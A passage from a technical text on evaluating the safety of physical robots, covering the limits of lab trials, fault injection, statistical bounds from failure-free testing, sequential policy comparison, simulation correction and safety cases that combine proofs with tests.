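Physical tests take a lot of labour. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, the Toyota team's 1,800 trials would take 150 hours. Peng and colleagues ran only a fifth as many in 2026. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, physical testing is limited in its range of scenarios, exposure and duration. A laboratory that repeats one task 50 times tests one scenario for a few hours, and may miss a fault that appears only after the motors have run hot all day.

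The robot and its surroundings also change during a long series of trials. Gripper pads wear smooth, cameras shift slightly on their mounts, and the pushing itself probably wore down the plastics that Ma and Rodriguez tested. Random order spreads these changes fairly across the policies but doesn't remove them. Trials run only with new gripper pads give no evidence of how the robot performs with worn ones. Engineers can repeat a few reference trials at the start and end of each day to check whether the set-up has drifted.

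People in a laboratory are unusually careful, and an engineer often stands next to the robot with a hand on the emergency stop. If the engineer presses it in five of 100 runs and the robot never hits anything, a report of "no collisions in 100 runs" would omit that five runs were stopped when a collision may have been about to happen. A fair report would state that 95 runs needed no intervention and five did, and would give the robot's speed and distance from the obstacle at each stop.

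Volunteers also behave differently from ordinary users. A participant in a handover experiment, such as one with BERT 2, has usually received instructions and knows somebody is watching. A worker in the third month on the job may reach across the robot while talking to a colleague. Longer trials in a real workplace reduce this difference because people get used to the robot, but such trials also require reliable protection against the failures they are meant to find.

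### Testing hazards that nobody can stage

Some situations are too dangerous to test with a person, such as a child running in front of a warehouse robot. Engineers instead replace the person, slow the robot down or restrain it, and each of these changes makes the test less realistic.

A dummy can take the person's place. It can carry force sensors, and a motorised track can pull it into the robot's path at the same speed in every trial. But a dummy doesn't flinch, step back or grab the gripper. The detector may also recognise a dummy more or less reliably than a real person. Engineers can check this by having a person walk past at a safe distance and comparing the detection rates. A stationary dummy is a poor substitute for someone falling, so the tests should also vary its posture.

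Reduced speed makes contact less dangerous, since halving the speed halves the peak force in the formula above. Stopping distance, however, isn't proportional to speed. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second it stops within 22 cm. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 90 cm, rather than the 65 cm that proportional scaling would give, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Engineers can measure stopping distance at several low speeds, fit the formula for *D*, and then confirm the result at full speed in an empty aisle or with a dummy.

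A slow test can also hide software problems, because the robot has more time to detect a person and a late message matters less. If a policy was trained on demonstrations at normal speed, slow motion may produce observations that were not in its training data, so it could behave better or worse than it would in use.

A tether can catch a two-legged robot when it falls, for example during a test that cuts the power to one leg. If the rope is tight, it carries some of the robot's weight and damps its swaying, so the robot seems more stable than it is. A slack rope interferes less but lets the robot fall further before catching it. Either way, the test doesn't show where the robot would have landed, or how hard. A sensor in the rope can record when the rope pulls on the robot, and the engineers should count any trial where this happens as a fall.

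Engineers can also split a hazardous situation into parts that are safe to test. For a robot that carries hot drinks, they could fill the cup with cold water and measure how often it spills near a dummy. In separate trials, they could watch how people move around the robot when it carries a closed, empty cup. They could then combine the results to estimate how often a spill would reach somebody. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way around a hot, open cup, although they might well stay farther away.

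### Faults that appear only on the real robot

A test on hardware includes whatever the engineers forgot to model. For example, the surgical robot RAVEN II lacked a feedback signal that a simulation built from its specification would have included.

Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, planted faults in two real two-armed robots and tested how well people could fix them with the help of an AI agent. The researchers unplugged cables, swapped a working camera for a broken one, pressed an emergency-stop button that then stayed locked, and changed software settings. The participants didn't know which faults were present. On one robot, novices who used the agent fixed all the faults, while operators with a general-purpose coding assistant fixed 76%. On the other robot, the figures were 100% and 99%. This is limited evidence about the agent because there were only 12 scenarios and the two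 groups were made up of different people.

Software checks are not enough because some faults are physical. A missing camera image can result from a wrong device number, an unsuitable driver or an unplugged cable. If the device number is wrong and the cable is also faulty, fixing only one will not restore the image, and a person has to handle the cable.

The final check in Ham and colleagues' system combines a run of the real robot, ten seconds long by default, with checks of its devices and settings. This is enough to detect an unplugged cable, but a cable that loses contact only when the arm is fully stretched, or after an hour of vibration, could still pass. To find such a fault, engineers would have to move the arm through its whole range under load and record for much longer.

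## What a count of passed tests says about risk

Even a carefully run series of trials produces a count, such as "no collisions in 100 runs". The lowest risk engineers can claim from this count depends on how many runs they did, how they chose them, and whether the robot has changed since.

### The bound from trials without a failure

Suppose that a robot fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next. The probability of passing all *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

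*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and the approximation is close once *n* is above about 50.

| Trials, all passed | Failure probability at most | Success probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.70% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Ten passes in ten tests are therefore evidence only of a success rate above about 74%. A robot that drops one cup in four on average would still carry ten in a row without a drop about 6% of the time.

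The 95% means that engineers who use this method on many robots will state a true bound at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular robot meets the bound, which also depends on how good such robots usually are. The bound itself depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives a lower bound of 86.1%, while the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

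One failure raises the 3 in 3/*n* to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. A single collision in 100 runs therefore raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to miles and hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

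Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and estimating their rate takes longer than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a bell curve. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Fleets have grown since 2016, but a fleet that can cover hundreds of millions of miles is usually carrying passengers already, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to put it on the road.

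Targets for civil aircraft are stricter. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They then ask what an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

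*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand without one. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion from the average time to failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

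Fixing bugs found during testing does not close the gap. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the software less. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the bug records of six programs to the aircraft target and estimated that finding only the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

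Functions that a robot rarely needs are an exception, because engineers can trigger them much more often than they occur in use. Suppose the warehouse robot makes an emergency stop once a day, and engineers can stage one every minute. In a week they can test 10,000 stops, as many as the robot would make in 27 years. If all succeed, the failure probability per stop is at most 0.03%. This doesn't work for a policy that chooses a new action many times a second, because its tests can't run much faster than normal operation unless they are simulated.

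### How robot tests break the assumptions

The bound assumes independent trials, but robot trials often share a cause of success or failure. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation among the reasons trials are not independent. In the *Alpha* campaign, five runs used the same block position, planner and physics, so together they gave only as much evidence as one run.

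A rule of thumb shows how much this can matter. If trials come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation *r*, then *n* trials carry about as much information as

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. For 100 trials in ten sessions of ten, with *r* = 0.3, this is only 27, and the bound for a clean record rises from 3.0% to about 10.5%. A clean record gives no way to estimate *r*, because every result is the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a very slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

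The trials must also be a random sample of the situations in which the robot will work. If the warehouse robot passes 1,000 trials in daylight, its failure probability in daylight is at most 0.3%. But if a tenth of its work is at dusk, when the engineers never tested it, its overall failure probability could be as high as 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%. The trials don't rule out that it fails every time at dusk, though nobody expects that. A few dozen passed trials at dusk would lower this upper limit far more than additional daylight trials would.

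Finally, the robot must stay the same throughout the trials. Suppose it hits a shelf in run 60, the engineers correct the software, and it passes 40 more runs. Only those 40 runs test the new version, and they support a bound of 7.2%. Counting the earlier passes would assume that the correction broke nothing, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate, or the number of past observations the policy receives, creates a different system.

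A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so a team that restarts the count after every failure, without fixing anything, will soon have ten straight passes. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from a count of passes is valid only if the team sets the number of trials in advance and reports all of them.

### Measuring harm given a fault

Fault injection reduces the amount of testing needed because engineers don't have to wait for faults. If λ_*f* is the rate at which fault *f* occurs in use, and *h*_*f* is the probability that it leads to harm once it has occurred, then the risk per hour from the faults on the list is

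Σ_*f* λ_*f* × *h*_*f*.

The *fault coverage* is the probability that the system handles a fault safely. If every fault ends either in harm or in safe handling, *h*_*f* is one minus the fault coverage. A campaign can measure *h*_*f* directly.

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera freezes once per 1,000 hours, and 2 of 100 injected freezes end with the robot hitting a dummy. The estimated coverage is 98%, and the estimated risk is 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour, or one in 50,000 hours. The 95% upper bound on *h*_*f* is 6.2%, so the bound on the risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The 100 injections might take two days, whereas reaching the same bound by waiting for natural freezes would take about 48,000 hours, or five and a half years, of operation without harm.

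The campaign provides no evidence about the fault rate, because the engineers decide how often the camera freezes. The rate has to come from maintenance logs, the manufacturer's data or another source, and it has its own uncertainty. If the "once per 1,000 hours" comes from five freezes in 5,000 hours of logs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.1 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than six times the original estimate. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the product could be as low as 90%.

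Shah and colleagues use a sum of the same form for their motion-planning chips. For each component, they multiply the amount of memory, the raw rate of flipped bits per unit of memory, and the probability that a flip affects the result. The raw rate depends on how the chip was made, the surrounding conditions and the altitude, none of which a fault-injection program can measure. They express results in *failures in time* (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours. The international standard IEC 61508 allows an electronic system at most 10,000 FIT at its least strict safety level and 10 at its strictest. The camera example comes to 20,000 FIT, twice the limit for the least strict level.

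Common faults need many more injections than rare ones to reach the same bound on risk. Suppose a message arrives late once every ten hours, and none of 100 injected delays causes harm. The bound on *h*_*f* is 3.0%, so the bound on the risk is 0.1 × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻³ per hour. This is about 50 times the bound for the frozen camera. The engineers would need about 5,000 injected delays, all harmless, to make the two bounds equal. A campaign that gives every fault the same number of runs, as many do, can leave most of the uncertainty in the faults that occur most often.

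The estimate of *h*_*f* is valid for the sum only if the injected faults are representative and engineers inject them at random moments of normal operation, not at the worst moments a guided search can find.

The sum omits unlisted faults, and it omits combinations of faults unless engineers list each combination separately. It also omits harm that occurs without a fault, which may exceed the whole sum, since capable policies often break safety rules in ordinary runs. Engineers can add a term for this harm, but they have to estimate it from ordinary trials, where the 3/*n* bound applies again.

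### How many faults to inject

A computer chip has too many possible faults for engineers to inject them all, so they usually inject a random sample. Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, observed that published studies never stated how much confidence such a sample deserved, and worked out how large it has to be. If there are *N* possible faults, the sample size is

*n* = *N* / [1 + *e*²(*N* − 1)/(*t*²*p*(1 − *p*))].

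Here *e* is the margin of error, *t* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%), and *p* is a guess at the share of faults that cause a failure. The cautious guess is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. When *N* is very large, the formula reduces to *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*². This form is more useful for a robot, because a fault can begin at any moment and last for any length of time, so the possible cases can't be counted. With *p* = 0.5, a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 385 injections.

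In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) checked the approach against campaigns that injected every possible fault into the weights of two image classifiers. The smaller network had 17 million possible faults, and injecting all of them took 37 days. The formula requires a sample of only 16,625 faults for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. The larger network had 141 million possible faults but needed a sample of almost the same size, 16,639.

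The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, and Ruospo and colleagues stress that this isn't true in a neural network. Flipping a high bit in a weight's exponent can change the weight enormously, while flipping its last bit hardly changes it. The sample therefore supports a claim about the whole network but not about its parts. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections fall in the first layer of the smaller network, so the margin of error for that layer is about 25 percentage points.

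Sampling every bit position in every layer separately would take 4.9 million injections. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to about 208,000 by using a smaller *p* for bits whose flips barely change the weights. If a bit that looks harmless is in fact critical, its sample will be too small for the stated margin of error.

A margin of 1 point is also of little use when harm is rare. If one fault in 1,000 causes harm, an estimate of "0.1%, plus or minus 1 point" is compatible with a rate ten times as high. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 injections, enough to produce about 96 harmful outcomes. Kalra and Paddock needed the same number of events for road deaths, because relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of events observed.

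### Stopping a comparison early

Finding out which of two policies is better also takes more trials than most developers run. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten trials per task and reports that this leaves a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way.

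If a developer sees no clear result after 50 trials, it is a mistake to run 20 more and repeat an ordinary statistical test, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a "significant" difference to arise by luck. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that allows a look after every trial.

The evaluator first sets the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring a winner, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy, say 100. In each round, both policies run once. The state of the comparison after a round consists of the number of rounds so far and each policy's number of successes. In advance, a program calculates how likely each state would be if the policies were equally good, and marks as many states as possible for stopping without exceeding the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring a winner.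 It checks this limit for a range of success rates that the two policies could share, from 0 to 100%. STEP spreads the acceptable chance evenly over the rounds, so with these settings the chance of wrongly declaring a winner can grow by at most 0.05 percentage points per round.

In a towel-folding task on a real two-armed robot, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. An evaluator using STEP could have declared a winner after 19 trials of each, or after 23 with the maximum set at 500. In a harder case, OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76% of 100 trials and Octo-Base in 68%. The STEP result was inconclusive, which doesn't mean that the policies are equally good. If 76% and 68% were the true rates, the evaluator would need to allow up to 500 trials per policy to be confident of a conclusive result.

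STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It handles only pass-or-fail results, but a follow-up, *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (2026), scores how much of the task the robot completed. The follow-up's method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

Early stopping helps least when the outcome is rare, as safety violations should be. In one simulated task, one policy succeeded in 3% of its trials and the other in none, and STEP needed 225 trials of each to tell them apart with a stricter 1% chance of error. It is equally hard to tell a policy that breaks a rule in 3% of runs from one that never does. STEP's guarantee on the chance of error also fails if the trials are not independent.

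### Correcting a simulation with a few real runs

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real runs are unbiased but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them. They run the policy in *n* real situations and in matching simulations of the same situations, then in *N* further simulations. In the simplest version, the estimate of real performance is

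(1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ,

where *Y*ᵢ is the real score in situation *i* and *f*ᵢ is the simulated one. The second term is the average of the extra simulations. The first, called the *rectifier*, is the average error of the simulator in the paired runs.

For example, the warehouse robot might complete 97% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 60 paired runs, it might succeed 57 times in simulation (95%) and 54 times in reality (90%). The rectifier is the difference between those two rates, −5 points, and adding it to 97% gives a corrected estimate of 92%.

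With enough simulations, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier. The method therefore helps only if *Y* − *f* varies less from one situation to the next than *Y* does. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues averaged each simulated score over many slightly different starting positions, which makes the scores vary less and lowers the correlation needed.

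They tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up and place about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the second policy did well with most objects, and the simulator could no longer predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to −0.05, and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

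Simulation may be a poor guide to real safety violations, because most runs end without one and the exceptions are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between simulated and real violation rates across matched conditions. That figure compares conditions, not individual runs, but it gives little reason to expect that simulation can reduce the number of physical tests needed.

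Rare harm is also hard to bound with simulations. Suppose the warehouse robot causes no harm in 60 real runs, in simulations of the same 60 runs, or in 10,000 more simulations. The corrected estimate is zero, but the 60 matching pairs show only that the simulator misses a real harm in at most 4.9% of runs. The bound on real harm is therefore no better than the 60 real runs give alone.

The statistical guarantee also requires the real and simulated situations to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of physical objects with matching 3D models, so most of their extra simulations used objects from a separate library, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. How far the guarantee holds for their results depends on that resemblance.

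### Adding prior confidence to failure-free operation

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified its code, or built similar systems that worked well. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the test results then update. But to specify a full prior, engineers must state how likely every possible rate is, and they seldom have enough evidence to be that detailed.

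Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to specify only the part of a prior that they can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method considers every prior that agrees with the stated evidence, updates each one with the test results, and reports the worst answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to catastrophic robot failures, which engineers hope never to have data on.

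Suppose that, after verifying a robot's emergency-stop software, an assessor has confidence θ that it contains no fault that could make it fail, so that *p* = 0. The assessor makes no claim about *p* if this is wrong. The software then handles *n* independent demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that *p* is at most some bound *b*. In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies just above *b*, where the software is too unreliable but has the best chance of passing. Bayes' rule then gives

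confidence ≥ θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

For a bound of one failure in 1,000 demands and a target of 95% confidence, the required number of clean tests depends on θ:

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without a prior, the ordinary bound requires 2,995 tests. Verification that justifies a prior confidence of 90% reduces that number by three-quarters. At 95%, the assessor needs no tests, because the prior alone supports the conclusion. For a bound of 10⁻⁹, even a prior confidence of 90% leaves about 750 million tests. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded, using ordinary Bayesian methods, that a claim of extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing has to rest on a strong prior belief.

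Such a belief is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all *k* projects so far, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Eight successes give 90%, but only if the new project is similar to the earlier ones and the earlier systems were as reliable as claimed. A proof can raise θ for a few lines of code such as a speed limiter, though the proof may contain an error or describe the robot inaccurately. Nobody has a good reason to assign a substantial probability to the claim that a learned policy with billions of parameters will never fail.

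A weaker prior may not help. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that *p* is below 0.001 but can't claim that it is zero. Then no number of failure-free tests can guarantee more than 90% confidence in that bound, because in the worst case *p* is either just below 0.001 or just above it, and passed tests can't distinguish the two.

A single failure proves that *p* is not zero, which removes the basis of the table above. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that with other priors too, each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

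They also studied tests that may not be independent and found strange results. An assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system will eventually lose confidence as it passes more tests without a failure, and in some cases a few failures would justify more confidence in it than none. This is probably because a very long run of identical results suggests that the tests are repeating one another, while a few failures among many passes would show that the tests vary.

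Later work relaxes the requirement that the system never changes. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), assessors can still use some evidence from before an update if they can justify assuming that the update made the system no worse. The paper also describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company puts a few vehicles into service, claims only that they will probably operate without failure for a limited period, and adds more vehicles as it accumulates operation without failure.

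Safety claims are much easier to support when they cover short periods. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of ignorance, a warehouse robot that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 100,000. A company that used this approach would still expose people to robots of unproven safety, but only to a few at a time and for short periods.

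## Combining tests and proofs in a safety case

No feasible number of trials can establish a very low failure rate, so the safety case for a dangerous robot usually needs proofs as well. A proof rests on assumptions about the real robot, which engineers have to test. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) checked one robot by proof, simulation and experiment, and used disagreements between the results to find mistakes in their models and requirements.

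### One handover, three methods

The robot was BERT 2, the table-assembly robot that checks a person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure before it lets go of an object. It follows gaze and hand position with a motion-tracking system and senses pressure from the positions of its own fingers. Webster and colleagues set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory or 60% for a research laboratory. They added seven other requirements, such as a speed limit for the robot's hand near a person.

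The proof used a model of the robot and the person, about 300 lines long, written for PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*. PRISM explores every sequence of events that a model allows and computes the probability that a property holds. The simulation ran the robot's real control code in Gazebo with a simulated person. Ten volunteers then took part in the physical experiment. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then made ten attempts that counted.

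In the first results, the model checker gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, but the simulated robot succeeded in 80 of 100 runs and the volunteers in 88 of 100.

In simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the object before the person had taken it, a possibility that nobody had considered and that the formal model left out. The program that scored the simulated runs originally began checking only once all three sensor conditions held, so it would have produced no result if the object was already on the floor. The researchers changed the program to start checking when the robot grasps the object.

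But the simulator exaggerated the problem. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, whereas the real one dropped it 3 times in 100 in a separate test of grasping and carrying. The researchers replaced default values for masses, materials and joint limits with realistic ones. They also used the 12 failures in the tests with volunteers to adjust the simulation. In seven of these, the robot didn't register a gentle pull, so by trial and error they lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1. In three others, the motion tracker briefly lost the object, and they made the simulated tracker do the same. The other two failures were drops. In 500 new simulated runs, the success rate was 87.8%.

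The formal model took longer to repair:

| Version of the formal model | Computed success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor error rates | 100.0% |
| Sensor error rates from the experiment | 100.0% |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Drops in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

Putting the measured error rates into the model made almost no difference because the researchers had entered error rates for whole handovers as if they were for single sensor readings. The pressure sensor's measured 7.1%, for example, was the share of handovers it spoiled. In the model, the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading only delayed the handover.

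The crash in the last row occurred in one of the 500 simulation runs, when the control software couldn't connect to the motion planner in time and stopped working. The load on the simulation computer may have caused it, in which case the crash might never happen on the real robot. But 100 physical runs couldn't rule it out, since a crash with a probability of 0.2% would appear in only 18% of experiments of that size. The researchers therefore kept it in the model.

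The researchers had tuned both models to the experiment, so the agreement between the final figures of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% is weaker confirmation than it appears. The formal result is now the product 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880, and the first three factors come from the volunteers' runs. The uncertainty of those 100 runs also remains. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 80 to 94%, which is narrow enough to show that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone would have given a similar success rate. The list of mistakes was more useful, because a safety case that relied on the original proof would have claimed near-perfect handovers.

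### Requirements that the comparison left unresolved

The researchers did not make the same repairs for the other seven requirements, and the results show how a method can produce a pass without testing much.

One requirement is that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready. The model checker gave a 100% probability that the robot meets this requirement. But the person in the model always looks, reaches and pulls correctly, and the sensors never report readiness by mistake, so the result gives little assurance about a distracted person. The experiment can't provide that assurance either, because after their training the volunteers were ready every time.

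The simulation tested this requirement in 53 runs, and the robot passed them all. But the scoring program treated the person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it could detect a mistake in the control logic but not a wrong sensor reading. The same definition distorted the results for the opposite requirement, that the robot must hand over the object to a person who is ready. The robot met it in all 446 simulated runs that tested it but in only 88 of 98 physical runs.

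The model checker could not assess the speed requirements because the formal model had no speeds or distances. In tests, the robot moved too fast at the start in 20 of 98 physical runs and 63 of 500 simulated ones, and the researchers recommended a speed limit for that phase. Another requirement limits the robot's hand to 250 millimetres per second within 10 cm of the person. The robot complied in all 90 physical runs that tested this requirement, but no simulated run tested it because the simulated person never came that close.

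A safety case should therefore state how many runs actually tested each requirement. This comparison was manageable because a handover is short and has few steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists as an open problem how to extend the approach beyond such narrowly defined tasks.

### A stopping-distance proof and its assumptions

An invented example shows how one proof and its tests fit into a safety case. A robot arm works at a bench and uses a camera to stay clear of people's hands. If the camera freezes, the arm must stop within 0.15 metres. Suppose that the arm moves at speed *v*, the software takes a time *T*_d to detect the freeze and order a stop, and the brakes then slow the arm evenly to a standstill in a time *T*_b. The arm travels

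*D* = *vT*_d + *vT*_b/2,

because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. At 0.5 metres per second, with 0.2 seconds for detection and 0.15 for braking, this is 0.1 + 0.0375 = 0.1375 metres. The engineers prove that the distance can't be greater if the speed and both times stay within these limits. Their argument then has this structure:

- Claim: after a camera freeze, the arm stops within 0.15 m.
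  - Evidence: a proof that it travels at most 0.1375 m under the following assumptions.
  - Assumption: the arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s.
    - Evidence: a proof about the speed limiter, and speed measurements.
  - Assumption: the software orders a stop within 0.2 s of the freeze.
    - Evidence: injected camera freezes, timed from the last fresh image.
  - Assumption: the brakes stop the arm evenly within 0.15 s.
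    - Evidence: physical braking tests with a 1 kg load.

Engineers often draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions, as Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*.

Now the arm gets a new job with a much heavier payload, and braking takes 0.3 seconds. The arm travels 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175 metres, so the claim is false. The proof is still correct, since it only covers an arm that brakes within 0.15 seconds. A reader can find the problem in the last line of the tree, which lists braking tests with a 1 kg load. If that line had listed only "physical braking tests", the problem would have been easy to miss.

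The engineers could restrict the payload, fit stronger brakes or slow the arm down. With the same braking force, a speed limit of 0.44 metres per second for heavy loads would reduce the distance to 0.146 metres. They would need to confirm this with new braking tests, because the brakes might also heat up and weaken under the heavier load.

The formula also shows how accurate the tests need to be. With the original payload, detection could take up to 0.225 seconds before the arm exceeded its limit, which is 25 milliseconds more than the assumed 0.2 seconds. If the detector waits for five identical images from a camera that sends 30 per second, the wait alone can take 0.167 seconds, leaving 33 milliseconds of the assumed time for everything else. The engineers should therefore inject freezes while the processor is at its heaviest load.

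Measuring the braking time isn't enough to check the third assumption. If the brakes do nothing for 0.05 seconds and then stop the arm evenly in 0.1, the total is still 0.15 seconds, but the arm travels 0.05 metres instead of 0.0375, which uses up the entire margin. A stopping test of the kind used for industrial robots would show the extra distance, because it records distance as well as time.

### What tests add to a proof

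Besides checking assumptions, tests cover effects that the proof leaves out. The stopping proof deals only with the distance the arm travels, not with whether a sudden stop spills hot coffee or leads a person to reach in to help. Engineers could add the coffee to the model, but they would need experiments to find out how it sloshes. For behaviour that depends on people or on a learned policy, there may be no useful model to add.

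Tests also exercise safeguards that rarely operate in ordinary use, such as the detector for frozen images. Injecting a frozen image tests the whole chain, including the connection between the stop order and the brakes, which testing the two components separately could miss. In the space-debris project described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, researchers injected faults into the grasping system to check that its monitoring software detected them.

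A test can also refute a claim. One reliable measurement of 0.16 metres proves that the arm doesn't always stop within the required 0.15 metres, even if it did so in a thousand other tests. The theorem is that the arm stops in time if the assumptions hold, so either an assumption failed or the proof or the measurement is wrong. The engineers can then look up the speed, detection time and braking record for that run. If all three were within their limits, the engineers need to check the proof and the measuring equipment. Webster and colleagues searched for the cause in much the same way when BERT 2 failed in 12 of 100 handovers after a computed success rate of 100%.

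Assumptions can also fail after the tests end. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose marking assumptions in the safety case and having the robot monitor them while it operates. When an assumption fails, the software reopens the claim that depends on it. For example, the robot arm could estimate its payload from its motor currents and stay below full speed when the payload exceeds 1 kg.

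Their example is a nuclear inspection robot that slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. So far, they have implemented only the design stage, with a program that updates part of the safety case when formal results change. The monitoring stage is a proposal. It would also need its own fault injection, because a payload monitor that never raises an alarm could be broken.

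### Choosing faults with a formal model

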